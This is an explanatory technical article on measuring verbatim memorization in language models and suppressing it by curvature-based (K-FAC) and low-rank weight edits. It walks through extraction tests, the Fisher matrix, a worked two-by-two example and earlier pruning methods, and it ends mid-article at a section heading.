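# Removing Memorized Training Text from Language Models by Curvature-Based and Low-Rank Weight Edits

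## What is a memorized training sequence, and what would it mean to remove one?

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict each token of a text, a word or fragment of a word, from the tokens before it. Most of what a model learns is general, such as grammar, widely known facts or the usual structure of a computer program. But a model can also reproduce particular passages of its training data word for word, which researchers call memorization. Several groups have tried to stop this after training by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, 2025) proposes deleting the parts of certain weight matrices to which the model's average prediction error is least sensitive.

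Recitation can extend to an entire book. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has published, the six tokens "Mr. and Mrs. D" from the first line of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The model then wrote 50 tokens at a time, continuing from its own output. The researchers helped only by inserting the next chapter heading at the ends of chapters, where the model tended to stop. The result was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This case is extreme, since most of the 14 models they tested had memorized little or nothing of most of the 200 books, and Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the same collection of books. But *Extracting books from production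 language models* (2026) also reports extracting long stretches of copyrighted books from four commercial systems.

Recitation matters for privacy because text scraped from the web contains phone numbers and addresses that a model may repeat to a stranger. It also matters for copyright. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, and courts have not settled whether weights that hold a memorized book are a copy of it. Recitation can also make tests of a model's abilities less reliable, because a right answer may show only recall if the training data included the test.

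### Prefix, suffix and greedy decoding

The usual test for memorization is to split a training passage in two, give the model the first part and check whether it produces the second. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this test by defining a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain some k-token string p followed directly by s, and the model outputs s when given p under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so each prompt has only one output. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable.

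Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, express the same idea with two numbers. A model has (n,k)-memorized a training sequence of n tokens if, given the first k tokens (the prefix), it reproduces the remaining n − k tokens (the suffix) exactly under greedy decoding. Merullo and colleagues use a prefix of 64 tokens and a suffix of 48, so their main test is for (112,64)-memorization. (One passage of their paper swaps the two lengths, but the methods section and the appendix both give them as stated here.) For a second test set, of historical quotations, the suffix is only the last 8 tokens.

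This definition prevailed largely because it takes little compute to apply. Rival definitions depend on how a model would have behaved had it never seen the passage, and determining that can take hundreds or thousands of training runs. However, the result under this definition depends on the lengths chosen.

Models reproduce more memorized text when given a longer prefix. In a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text, Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of sequences from a six-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. Small changes of wording can matter as much as length. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2, an early model, continued the prompt "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi, but produced 799 digits when given "pi is 3.14159". But *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) compared prefixes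 of 32, 64 and 128 tokens, with and without other text before them, and found that the added text made less difference with longer prefixes. A 64-token prefix therefore gives a fairly stable result, but a passage that the model doesn't reproduce in this test may still come out with a longer prompt or another decoding method.

The suffix carries the opposite risk, because a competent model can guess a short one without having memorized it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended, which it cannot have memorized. With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate, measured on the unseen passages, was 1.84%. Guessing could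 therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

Merullo and colleagues work with smaller models of the same OLMo 2 family. Their 48-token suffixes meet this standard, but their 8-token quotations meet it less clearly. They argue that a quotation has one canonical wording, so even a short exact match is evidence of memorization. That is plausible for a famous line, but they would need a comparison with quotations the model had never seen to show how many of the matches were good guesses.

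### Often-repeated text and rare text

The definition also groups together passages that a model can reproduce for different reasons. Some, such as licence notices and other boilerplate, appear many times in the training data. A model can complete others, such as lists of consecutive numbers, without having memorized them. To see how common these are, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to a GPT-2 model trained on different text. It completed about 6% correctly, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases, while a model of similar size trained on the text in question completed 40%. Merullo and colleagues partly address this problem by discarding near-identical suffixes, such as templated code comments, before building their main test set.

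The remaining memorized text includes some that the model saw often and some that it saw rarely. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied the two separately in Pythia, a family of research models with published training data and snapshots from throughout training. They call a memorized sequence "recited" if it occurs more than five times in the training data and "recollected" if it occurs five times or fewer. They excluded code and repetitive patterns.

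For each sequence, they measured whether the weight change caused by training on it points in the direction that lowers the model's error on it, using a cosine where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For most of training, the one-billion-parameter model scored 0.3 to 0.4 on recited sequences, around 0.25 on recollected ones and about 0.18 on sequences it did not memorize. A more telling difference was that weight changes from all the other training text worked against the recited sequences throughout most of training, but had almost no effect on average on the recollected ones. This would explain why recited text needs many copies, because training on other text keeps overwriting it and each new copy restores it. A passage that survives on a few copies seems to be stored in a part of the weights that training on other text does not change.

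The study is small, with 32 sequences in each group, and leaves out one component of the training algorithm's updates. It is still a reason not to assume that an edit that works on often-repeated text will work equally well on rare text. The difference matters for privacy, because a private person's address may occur in only one or two documents, while famous books and quotations exist in many copies.

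### Measuring how close a match is

Exact matching is brittle. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences that an earlier exhaustive search had listed as memorized by Pythia, probably because small numerical differences between computers had changed a few tokens. An edit to the model can also change a token, so that the passage no longer matches exactly but is still easy to recognize.

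Merullo and colleagues therefore use three measures, all built on the Levenshtein distance d: the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the model's output into the true suffix. With L for the length of the suffix, they are:

- **Strict match:** d = 0, so the output equals the suffix token for token.
- **Loose match:** 1 − d/L ≥ 0.75, so the output is at least 75% similar.
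- **Normalized Levenshtein distance:** d/L, averaged over all test sequences. Zero means verbatim recitation, and higher values mean less of it.

Suppose the suffix has 48 tokens and the output differs from it by 12 edits. The normalized distance is 12/48 = 0.25 and the similarity is 0.75, so the output is a loose match but not a strict one. With one more edit, the similarity falls to about 0.73 and the output is no longer a loose match. For an 8-token quotation, a loose match allows at most two edits.

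Because the distance allows insertions and deletions, it stays small when a model recites the passage slightly out of position. If the model skips the first token and recites the rest, almost every token is in the wrong position, but the distance is only 2 because one token is missing at the start and there is one extra at the end. However, if the model retells the passage faithfully in other words, the removal counts as a complete success on all three measures.

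Stopping recitation is easy if nothing else matters, since setting every weight to zero would do it. Researchers therefore also report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of N tokens it is

exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) ),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On pile10k, the sample of mixed text that Merullo and colleagues use, the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scores 19.04 before any edit. A rise after the edit is a sign of general damage, although an average over all tokens can hide the loss of a particular skill.

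### Suppressing, removing, and matching a retrained model

Unlearning means trying to make a trained model forget something. A typical method starts from a forget set, the text the model should lose, and a retain set, the text on which its behaviour should stay the same. BalancedSubnet, the baseline method that *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) introduced, uses both sets to learn which individual weights to switch off. Merullo and colleagues compute their edit without either set, though they use known memorized passages to choose its settings.

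The word "unlearning" covers several goals, including suppression and removal. Suppression means that the model no longer recites the text under the tests used. Removal is a stronger goal, which requires that the weights no longer hold the information. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that treating the two as interchangeable misleads people about what these methods can do for legal compliance. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and found that most had only suppressed their target, because adjusting the network's internal activations brought back much of the "forgotten" information. That finding may not carry over to language models, but Merullo and colleagues are also cautious, making "no claims about fully removing memories" and expecting that suppressed text may resurface after further training.

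The two goals also have different legal weight. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, so dependable suppression might be enough to avoid that finding. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) treats a model as a copy of whatever anyone can reconstruct from it by any means. On that view, a model that suppresses a text would still be a copy of it as long as the text remained recoverable.

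The third goal is to match the model that would have resulted from training without the text. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", reserves the term for this goal alone. This goal differs from removal because the same information may also occur in documents that stay in the training data. In the study of books, Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, could not continue the original prose of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It did complete the passages that Coates quotes from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama, which are widely available online. A model retrained without Coates's book would presumably do the same.

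An edit can therefore suppress too much as well as too little. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) describes a dilemma in which penalizing a narrow set of outputs lets the information leak out in other forms, while penalizing a broad set also blocks answers that the remaining data support. If a retrained model would give a certain set of answers a total probability of 5%, an edit that forces this below 1% leaves the model more than four percentage points away from the third goal, even if it scores well on suppression.

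### The weights that an edit changes

Today's language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each token travels through the layers as a vector, a list of numbers. The two main parts of a layer are attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each token's vector separately. Merullo and colleagues edit only the MLP weights.

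In the OLMo 2 models each MLP contains three weight matrices. The gate and up projections each turn the incoming vector x into a longer one. The MLP passes the gate's result through a fixed nonlinear function σ and multiplies it, entry by entry, with the result of the up projection. The down projection then brings the product back to the original length:

MLP(x) = W_down ( σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x ).

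Each matrix on its own is a linear map, which is the property that matters for editing. If a matrix W is written as a sum of simpler matrices, its output Wx is the sum of their outputs. The simplest such matrix takes the component of x along one direction and produces a proportional output along another. Subtracting it from W removes its contribution to Wx and leaves the others unchanged.

Changing a few matrices in this way takes very little compute compared with retraining a large model, and demands for removal tend to come after training, often one at a time. One alternative, removing duplicates from the training data, reduces memorization, but Carlini and colleagues found that models still memorize some text that occurs only a few times. Another, filtering the output, leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the filter. An edit avoids both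 problems if recited text and general ability depend on parts of the matrices that are different enough to separate.

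## Why would the curvature of the loss show where memorized text is stored?

A weight matrix is a sum of simple matrices, and deleting only the ones that serve recitation requires a way to identify them. Merullo and colleagues rank them by the curvature of the loss. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, which for a language model is the logarithm of perplexity. For a fixed text, the loss depends only on the weights, and curvature describes how it behaves near the values the weights had when training ended.

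### Slope, curvature and the Hessian

The gradient lists the slopes of the loss: how fast it rises or falls as each weight increases. Near the end of training the gradient of the average loss is usually small, because a large one would mean that further training could still lower the loss easily. It therefore gives little information about which weights matter. Curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes, gives more. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) starts from the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of weights. The Hessian H appears in the standard approximation of the loss near a point,

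L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where θ is the full list of weights, δ a small change to them and ∇L the gradient. When the gradient is close to zero, the last term determines how much the loss rises.

An eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction v for which Hv = λv. Its eigenvalue λ is the curvature in that direction. Moving the weights a distance t along v raises the loss by about ½λt². A step of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.005 when λ = 1, and by about 0.00025 when λ = 0.05. The eigenvectors are at right angles to one another, so they split the weight space into separate directions that one can sort from sharp to flat.

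The quadratic approximation of the loss is accurate only for small changes to the weights. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC as a faster way to train networks, and added several safeguards because such approximations break down over larger changes. Deleting part of a weight matrix is a large change, so curvature can suggest which parts to delete first but doesn't reliably predict the damage.

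### The Fisher matrix

Nobody can write down the Hessian of a large language model, since its size grows with the square of the number of weights. Researchers often work instead with the Fisher information matrix, which needs only first derivatives:

F = E[ ∇log p(y | x) ∇log p(y | x)ᵀ ].

Here E means an average, x is the preceding text, y is a next token drawn from the model's own predictions, and the gradient is with respect to the weights. The curvature that F assigns to a direction v of length 1 is

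vᵀFv = E[ (v · ∇log p)² ],

the average squared sensitivity of the model's log-probabilities to a push along v.

According to Martens and Grosse, the Hessian and the Fisher matrix both average the second derivatives of the loss over the inputs, but the Hessian uses the labels in the training data and the Fisher matrix uses labels drawn from the model's predictions. The two matrices would be equal if the model's predictions matched the data perfectly.

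For this reason, Merullo and colleagues compute gradients using next tokens sampled from the model instead of the tokens that actually follow in the text. Using the actual tokens would give the "empirical Fisher", which lacks this link to curvature and which Martens and Grosse expected to work worse in training. Sampling also allows the use of unlabeled data, which helps with images but makes little difference for text, where the next token is always available.

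### How K-FAC makes the calculation affordable

K-FAC treats each weight matrix separately. Suppose a matrix W receives the vector a and produces Wa, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient with respect to W is then gaᵀ, a table whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢaⱼ. Each token's contribution to the Fisher matrix therefore depends on just two vectors. K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

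F_W ≈ G ⊗ A, with G = E[ggᵀ] and A = E[aaᵀ].

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which builds a large table by multiplying each entry of G by the whole of A. A records which input directions tend to be active, and G records which output directions the loss is sensitive to.

If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, then the matrix uvᵀ is an eigenvector of the large table, G ⊗ A, with curvature λμ. W is made up of these simple matrices, each with v as its input direction and u as its output direction, so K-FAC gives each of these pieces of W a curvature score.

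G and A take far less storage than the exact Fisher matrix. The configuration file for the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *OLMo-2-1124-7B / config.json*, lists token vectors of length 4,096 and MLP vectors of length 11,008. The gate projection therefore has 11,008 × 4,096 weights, or about 45.1 million. Its exact Fisher matrix would have the square of that number of entries, about 2 × 10¹⁵, and would take up about 8 petabytes at four bytes each. G has about 121 million entries and A about 17 million, so together they take up roughly 550 megabytes, almost 15 million times less. Merullo and colleagues estimated G and A from about 20 million tokens of training text, cut into sequences of 512 tokens.

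K-FAC replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages, which is exact only if the products of inputs in aaᵀ are uncorrelated with the products of gradients in ggᵀ. Martens and Grosse call this "a major approximation" and do not expect it to be exact in any realistic setting. In a small digit classifier with hidden layers of only 20 units, the approximation still reproduced the coarse structure of the exact matrix. It may be very inaccurate for memorized text, because an unusual input and an unusual gradient are likely to occur together.

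### Single memorized examples have sharp loss

The link between curvature and memorization comes from studies of individual training examples. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, deliberately overfitted image classifiers. For each training image, they nudged the pixels in random directions, measured how much the slope of the loss changed, and averaged the result over training. They compared these curvature scores with memorization scores that other researchers obtained by training thousands of models with and without particular images.

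The cosine similarity between the two lists was 0.82 on CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs, and 0.72 on the larger ImageNet. Lists of mostly positive scores tend to have a fairly high cosine similarity anyway, but an older curvature measure reached only 0.17 on CIFAR100, so the agreement is not automatic. In another test, Garg and colleagues gave wrong labels to 1% of the images in CIFAR10, a similar collection. A network can fit such images only by memorizing them. A randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher curvature score than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one 97.4% of the time.

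Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, supplied a theory. They define the memorization of an example as the amount by which training on it raises the model's chance of getting it right. Under assumptions about the stability of training, they prove that

memorization ≤ curvature / L + c,

where L is the largest possible loss and c does not depend on the example. Measurements on CIFAR100 and ImageNet followed a roughly linear trend, though less so at the extremes. The inequality works in one direction only. If c is small, low curvature rules out strong memorization, but high curvature merely allows it.

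*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The curvature of an individual image did not predict how often the model copied it. Across the training images as a whole, however, curvature rose together with the share of generated images that were copies. On a collection of faces, curvature on unseen images began to diverge from curvature on training images just as copying started to rise sharply. This divergence is a warning sign that can be detected without generating any images.

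Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, used curvature to find which parts of a generated image the model had memorized. They measured the curvature of the model's log-probability at each point of the image. High values also appeared where nothing was memorized, such as in a black background specified in the prompt, so they subtracted the curvature of a model that fits the data less closely. This located memorized regions in Stable Diffusion images better than an earlier attention-based method.

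All four of these studies measure curvature with respect to the input, such as the pixels of an image. An edit needs curvature with respect to the weights. Merullo and colleagues remark in a footnote that the distinction isn't important for their point, and for a single matrix the two are indeed related. If s = Wx is the matrix's output and H_s is the Hessian of the loss with respect to s, then the curvature is

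- WᵀH_sW with respect to the input x, and
- H_s ⊗ xxᵀ with respect to the weights W.

A loss that reacts sharply to s tends to be sharp in both respects. But the first expression also depends on the weights and the second on the input, so an example can rank high on one and low on the other. The image studies make it plausible, but do not establish, that a single memorized text has sharp loss with respect to a language model's MLP weights.

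### Averaged over many texts, the same directions look flat

Merullo and colleagues remove the flattest directions, even if individual memorized examples are sharp, because they average curvature over many texts. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, the company's plain-language account of the work, explains why averaging reverses the relationship. Changing the weights along a direction that only one memorized passage uses spoils that passage but leaves the loss on nearly all other text unchanged, so the average curvature is low. It is higher along a direction that many texts share, because a change there raises the loss a little on each.

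Suppose a model has memorized one text in a sample of 10,000. One direction has a curvature of 500 on that text and 0 on the other 9,999, so its average curvature is 500/10,000 = 0.05. Another direction has a curvature of 1 on every text, so its average is 1. The first direction is 20 times flatter on average, even though it is 500 times sharper on the memorized text.

Averaging over a dataset of n examples shrinks the curvature along a direction that only one of them uses by a factor of about n, as Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. Merullo and colleagues instead write that sharp directions belonging to specific examples point in different directions and "largely cancel in the average". This cannot be right for the matrix they use. Each text contributes an average of squares, (v · ∇log p)², to the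 curvature along v, and squares are never negative, so one text's contribution can't offset another's. Gradients and terms of the Hessian can cancel because they can be negative.

Dilution depends on how many texts use a direction. If 20 of the 10,000 texts were copies of the memorized passage, its direction would average 1 and look exactly like the shared one. Passages that occur very often should therefore be harder to separate from general ability than passages that occur once or twice. Merullo and colleagues do not sort their memorized texts by number of copies, so their results do not test this prediction.

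K-FAC strengthens the dilution because it treats inputs and gradients as independent. Suppose the curvature of 500 comes from a squared input component of 25 and a squared gradient component of 20, both zero on all other texts. K-FAC averages the two separately, to 0.0025 and 0.002, and multiplies them to get 0.000005, while the exact average is 0.05. Real inputs and gradients are rarely zero on all other texts, so the effect will usually be smaller. Still, K-FAC may place memorized text nearer the flat end of the ranking than the exact Fisher matrix would, and this error would help in removing recitation.

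A well-memorized passage may also contribute little Fisher curvature, even in the one text where it appears, because the model predicts it with near certainty. When the model is choosing between two tokens and gives one of them probability p, the Fisher curvature with respect to the difference between their logits is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

Bernstein and colleagues tested the averaging argument by computing the exact Fisher matrix for each layer of small networks instead of using K-FAC. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR10 and trained a classifier until it classified every training image correctly. They then kept only the part of a layer's weights along the sharpest eigenvectors of that layer's Fisher matrix. In the first layer, keeping about 45 eigenvectors gave near-maximum accuracy on real photographs, while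 the network classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more eigenvectors, with no separation between the two.

The same team trained a small transformer on regression problems, where the model had to infer a hidden rule from examples in its prompt. After long training, the model had memorized the rules in its training set and become worse at new ones. Keeping only the sharpest directions of the middle layer's MLP made the model worse on the memorized rules but better on new ones, where it regained about half the performance it had lost since its best point in training. Doing the same to that layer's attention weights only made the model worse. This fits with Merullo and colleagues editing only the MLPs.

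The choice of text for the average also matters. In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the training images wrong labels. One of the later layers separated memorized from ordinary images clearly when they computed the Fisher matrix from correctly labelled images only, and less clearly when they included the mislabelled ones. This is expected if averaging works by dilution, since one image in ten is too large a share to dilute. The result also suggests that Merullo and colleagues might get a cleaner ranking by leaving known memorized passages out of their sample.

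Dilution affects everything the model rarely uses, not only memorized passages. Less common facts and exact arithmetic may also depend on flat directions, and some flat directions may do nothing. *CurvDelta* (2026), a method for adding or removing knowledge, treats flat directions as spare capacity. If a change ΔW to a matrix uses only directions with a K-FAC curvature of at most κ, then its estimated harm to the behaviour being preserved is at most ½κ‖ΔW‖², where ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of the squared changes to the weights. This limits only the average harm, so an edit within the limit can still completely remove something that only a few texts need.

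### Do memorized texts use the flat directions?

Merullo and colleagues checked this directly in language models before editing anything. They fed the model memorized and ordinary ("clean") text and recorded the vectors x that arrived at each MLP. For a component C of a weight matrix, they computed the activation ratio

‖C x_mem‖ / ‖C x_clean‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A ratio above 1 means that the component responds more strongly to memorized text. Because this test concerns only what enters the matrix, they used the eigenvectors of A, and drew on the gradients only to rank them by curvature.

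At layer 22 of the seven-billion-parameter model, the flattest 50% of eigenvectors responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to clean text, while the sharpest 10% responded 26% more strongly to clean text. The preference for clean text weakened steadily across the bands in between, from sharpest to flattest.

Together, the two figures mean that the flattest half favours memorized text about 1.55 times as much as the sharpest tenth does (1.231 × 1.26). The separation is only partial. Memorized and ordinary text both use the flat and sharp directions, so deleting the flat ones is bound to affect both kinds of text.

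The result might also partly reflect the kind of text that models memorize. Randomly chosen examples from the memorized set include runs of numbers, a Spanish verb table and Bible verses. The eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that typical text uses most, and unusual text may depend less on them whether or not the model has memorized it. Comparing the memorized text with equally unusual text that the model had not memorized would show how much of the tilt is due to memorization.

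The vision experiments avoid this problem. Merullo and colleagues trained vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the pictures. The memorized pictures were therefore ordinary photographs, no more unusual than the rest. In the last layer, the 10% of eigenvectors with the highest curvature responded more than twice as strongly to clean pictures as to memorized ones. In the classifier of Bernstein and colleagues, the separation appeared elsewhere and not in the last layer, so there seems to be no general rule about which layer to edit.

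### Singular vectors and weight decay

Singular value decomposition provides a simpler ranking that requires no text. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered by how strongly each one amplifies its input. If the strong pieces supported general abilities and the weak ones stored memorized text, this ranking would work as well as curvature for locating memorized text.

In the language model, the pattern was less regular. Singular vectors separated the two kinds of text strongly in the last layer, but the strongest 10% there responded 26% more to memorized text, the opposite of the desired result. They also separated the two around layer 20, but only in the gate projection, and the bands did not fall in order as they did for curvature. In the vision model, singular vectors did not show the last-layer pattern that the K-FAC eigenvectors did. A piece's strength is not the same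 as its importance to the loss, because a piece can strongly amplify a direction that inputs seldom take.

How well curvature separates the two kinds of data depends on the weight decay used in training. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights stay large only if the training data keep pushing them up. Merullo and colleagues trained vision transformers that differed only in weight decay, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.6. The gap between sharp and flat eigenvectors tended to widen as weight decay rose, with a large jump at about 0.3, the value in the standard recipe. Singular vectors also separated the data somewhat better at higher weight decay, but never as clearly as the eigenvectors did.

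Merullo and colleagues relate this to an earlier finding that weight decay makes a matrix act mainly along fewer directions, which could leave more of the remaining directions to individual memorized examples. They did not repeat the comparison with language models, which would require training several from scratch. A ranking that works on OLMo 2 may therefore work less well on a model trained with weaker weight decay.

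## How do the K-FAC edit and singular-value truncation change the weights?

Merullo and colleagues tried two edits, each of which ranks the pieces of a weight matrix and deletes the lowest-ranked ones. The K-FAC edit ranks the pieces by average curvature, while singular-value truncation ranks them by singular value, which measures how much a piece amplifies its input. Both edits keep the matrix the same shape, so the edited model runs in the same software as before.

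### The K-FAC edit step by step

Goodfire compares the edit to principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most. Here the directions are those along which a change to the weights affects the loss most. For a matrix W that turns vectors of length q into vectors of length p, the steps are:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of training text, and average aaᵀ and ggᵀ to get the matrices A (q × q) and G (p × p).
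2. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of both, from largest to smallest: G = U_G diag(λ) U_Gᵀ and A = U_A diag(μ) U_Aᵀ. The columns of U_G are output directions uᵢ, and the columns of U_A are input directions vⱼ.
3. Express W in these directions by computing C = U_Gᵀ W U_A. The coefficient Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ measures how strongly W turns input along vⱼ into output along uᵢ.
4. Give each pair (i, j) the curvature λᵢμⱼ, and sort the pairs by it.
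5. Keep pairs from the top of the list until their curvatures add up to at least a fraction ρ of the total over all pairs.
6. Set Cᵢⱼ to zero for every other pair.
7. Convert back: W_edited = U_G (C ⊙ M) U_Aᵀ, where M has a 1 for each pair kept and a 0 for each pair deleted.

Steps 3 and 7 only change coordinates. If step 6 deleted nothing, step 7 would return W exactly. The edit involves no further training.

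The total in step 5 is easy to compute because the sum of λᵢμⱼ over all pairs equals (Σλᵢ)(Σμⱼ). Merullo and colleagues call this total the curvature mass, or "energy". They caution that numerical errors can distort the smallest eigenvalues, but this matters little for the edit because it deletes the lowest-ranked pairs regardless of their exact order.

In the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the researchers edited the gate and up projections of layers 23, 24 and 25 with ρ = 0.6, and left the down projections alone. These six of the model's 96 MLP matrices hold about 270 million weights, just under 4% of the model. The researchers chose these settings by trying thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 on different layers, alone and in groups of up to three, and judging the results on 500 memorized sequences. Since 0.6 was the strongest edit they tried and three was the largest number of layers, a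 stronger edit, or one spread over more layers, might have worked better.

For the vision transformers, they edited the up and down projections in the first and last layers, with ρ = 0.75. The statistics came from 10,000 training images.

With a threshold of 0.6, the edit keeps the sharpest pairs needed to reach 60% of the total curvature, which may be far fewer than 60% of the pairs. Suppose the eigenvalues of G and of A both fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The sharpest 89,000 or so of a gate projection's 45.1 million pairs would then hold 60% of the total, and the edit would delete the other 99.8%. It would delete only 40% if the eigenvalues were all equal. Merullo and colleagues give the threshold but not the number of pairs kept, so the settings are not enough to determine how much of each matrix the edit deleted.

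### A two-by-two example

A matrix with two inputs and two outputs is small enough to edit by hand. Suppose that G has the eigenvalues λ = (4, 1), that A has the eigenvalues μ = (3, 0.5), and that in these coordinates the weights are

C = [[1, 0.2], [0.3, 2]],

with one row for each output direction and one column for each input direction. The last column of the table gives the rise in loss that the quadratic approximation predicts if the edit deletes that coefficient.

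| Pair (i, j) | Curvature λᵢμⱼ | Coefficient Cᵢⱼ | Predicted cost ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.135 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| (2, 2) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The four curvatures add up to 17.5. With ρ = 0.6, the curvatures of the pairs kept must total at least 10.5. The pair (1, 1) has a curvature of 12, so the edit keeps it and deletes the other three. With ρ = 0.9, the total must be at least 15.75. The pairs (1, 1) and (2, 1) total only 15, so the edit also keeps (1, 2) and deletes only (2, 2).

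The choice of pairs depends on λ and μ, not on the coefficients in C. The edit can therefore delete a large coefficient, which can have a large effect, even though deleting one close to zero would change almost nothing. In the example, the first pair deleted has the largest of the four coefficients.

Ranking entries by the predicted increase in loss gives a different order. Deleting Cᵢⱼ moves the weights a distance |Cᵢⱼ| along a direction with curvature λᵢμⱼ, so it should raise the loss by about ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ². Entry (1, 2) would then be deleted first, with a predicted increase of 0.04. The predicted increase from deleting (2, 2), as the K-FAC edit does, is 25 times as large.

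### Optimal Brain Damage and the cost of a deletion

The formula for estimating the increase in loss is much older than the K-FAC edit. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) used it to make neural networks smaller. It scored each weight w as ½hw², where h is the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight, and deleted the weights with the lowest scores. It used this score rather than size alone because deleting a small weight can raise the loss a lot if the loss is sensitive to that weight.

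The score assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss is quadratic around it, and that the increases in loss from separate deletions add up. Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that reads handwritten digits. Deleting weights by score raised the error much less than deleting them by size. The predicted error was close to the measured error until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30%, after which the prediction was too low. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the weights and keep almost the same performance.

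The K-FAC edit deletes its pairs in a single pass, without retraining. If it deletes far more than 30% of a matrix, the predicted increases in loss are likely to be too low, though their order may still be a useful guide to which pairs to delete.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), objected that *Optimal Brain Damage* treats the Hessian's off-diagonal entries as zero, and so assumes that the increases in error from deleting individual weights add up. When those entries are large, deleting one weight changes how much deleting another increases the error. Hassibi and Stork's method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, accounts for these interactions and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion.

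Another solution is to choose coordinates in which the interactions are small. *EigenDamage* (Wang, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) uses the eigenvectors of G and A, as the K-FAC edit does. If K-FAC's approximation were exact, the Fisher matrix would be diagonal in these coordinates, and the predicted increases in loss would add up exactly. In a small digit classifier, the measured Fisher matrix was much closer to diagonal in these coordinates than in the original ones.

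Wang and colleagues scored each coefficient by λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ², which is twice the predicted increase in loss from removing it, and added up the scores in each row and column of C. They then deleted the rows and columns with low totals and retrained the network. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, an unpruned network reached 61.6% accuracy. At a pruning ratio of 50%, their method reached 58.2%, while four methods that applied similar loss estimates in the original coordinates reached between 51% and 54%. On the easier CIFAR10 with moderate pruning, the methods differed by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

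These results support the choice of coordinates in the K-FAC edit, because deletions do less damage in those coordinates. They provide little evidence on whether to use λᵢμⱼ or λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ², because all the methods compared took the size of the weights into account.

### Would ranking by cost remove more recitation?

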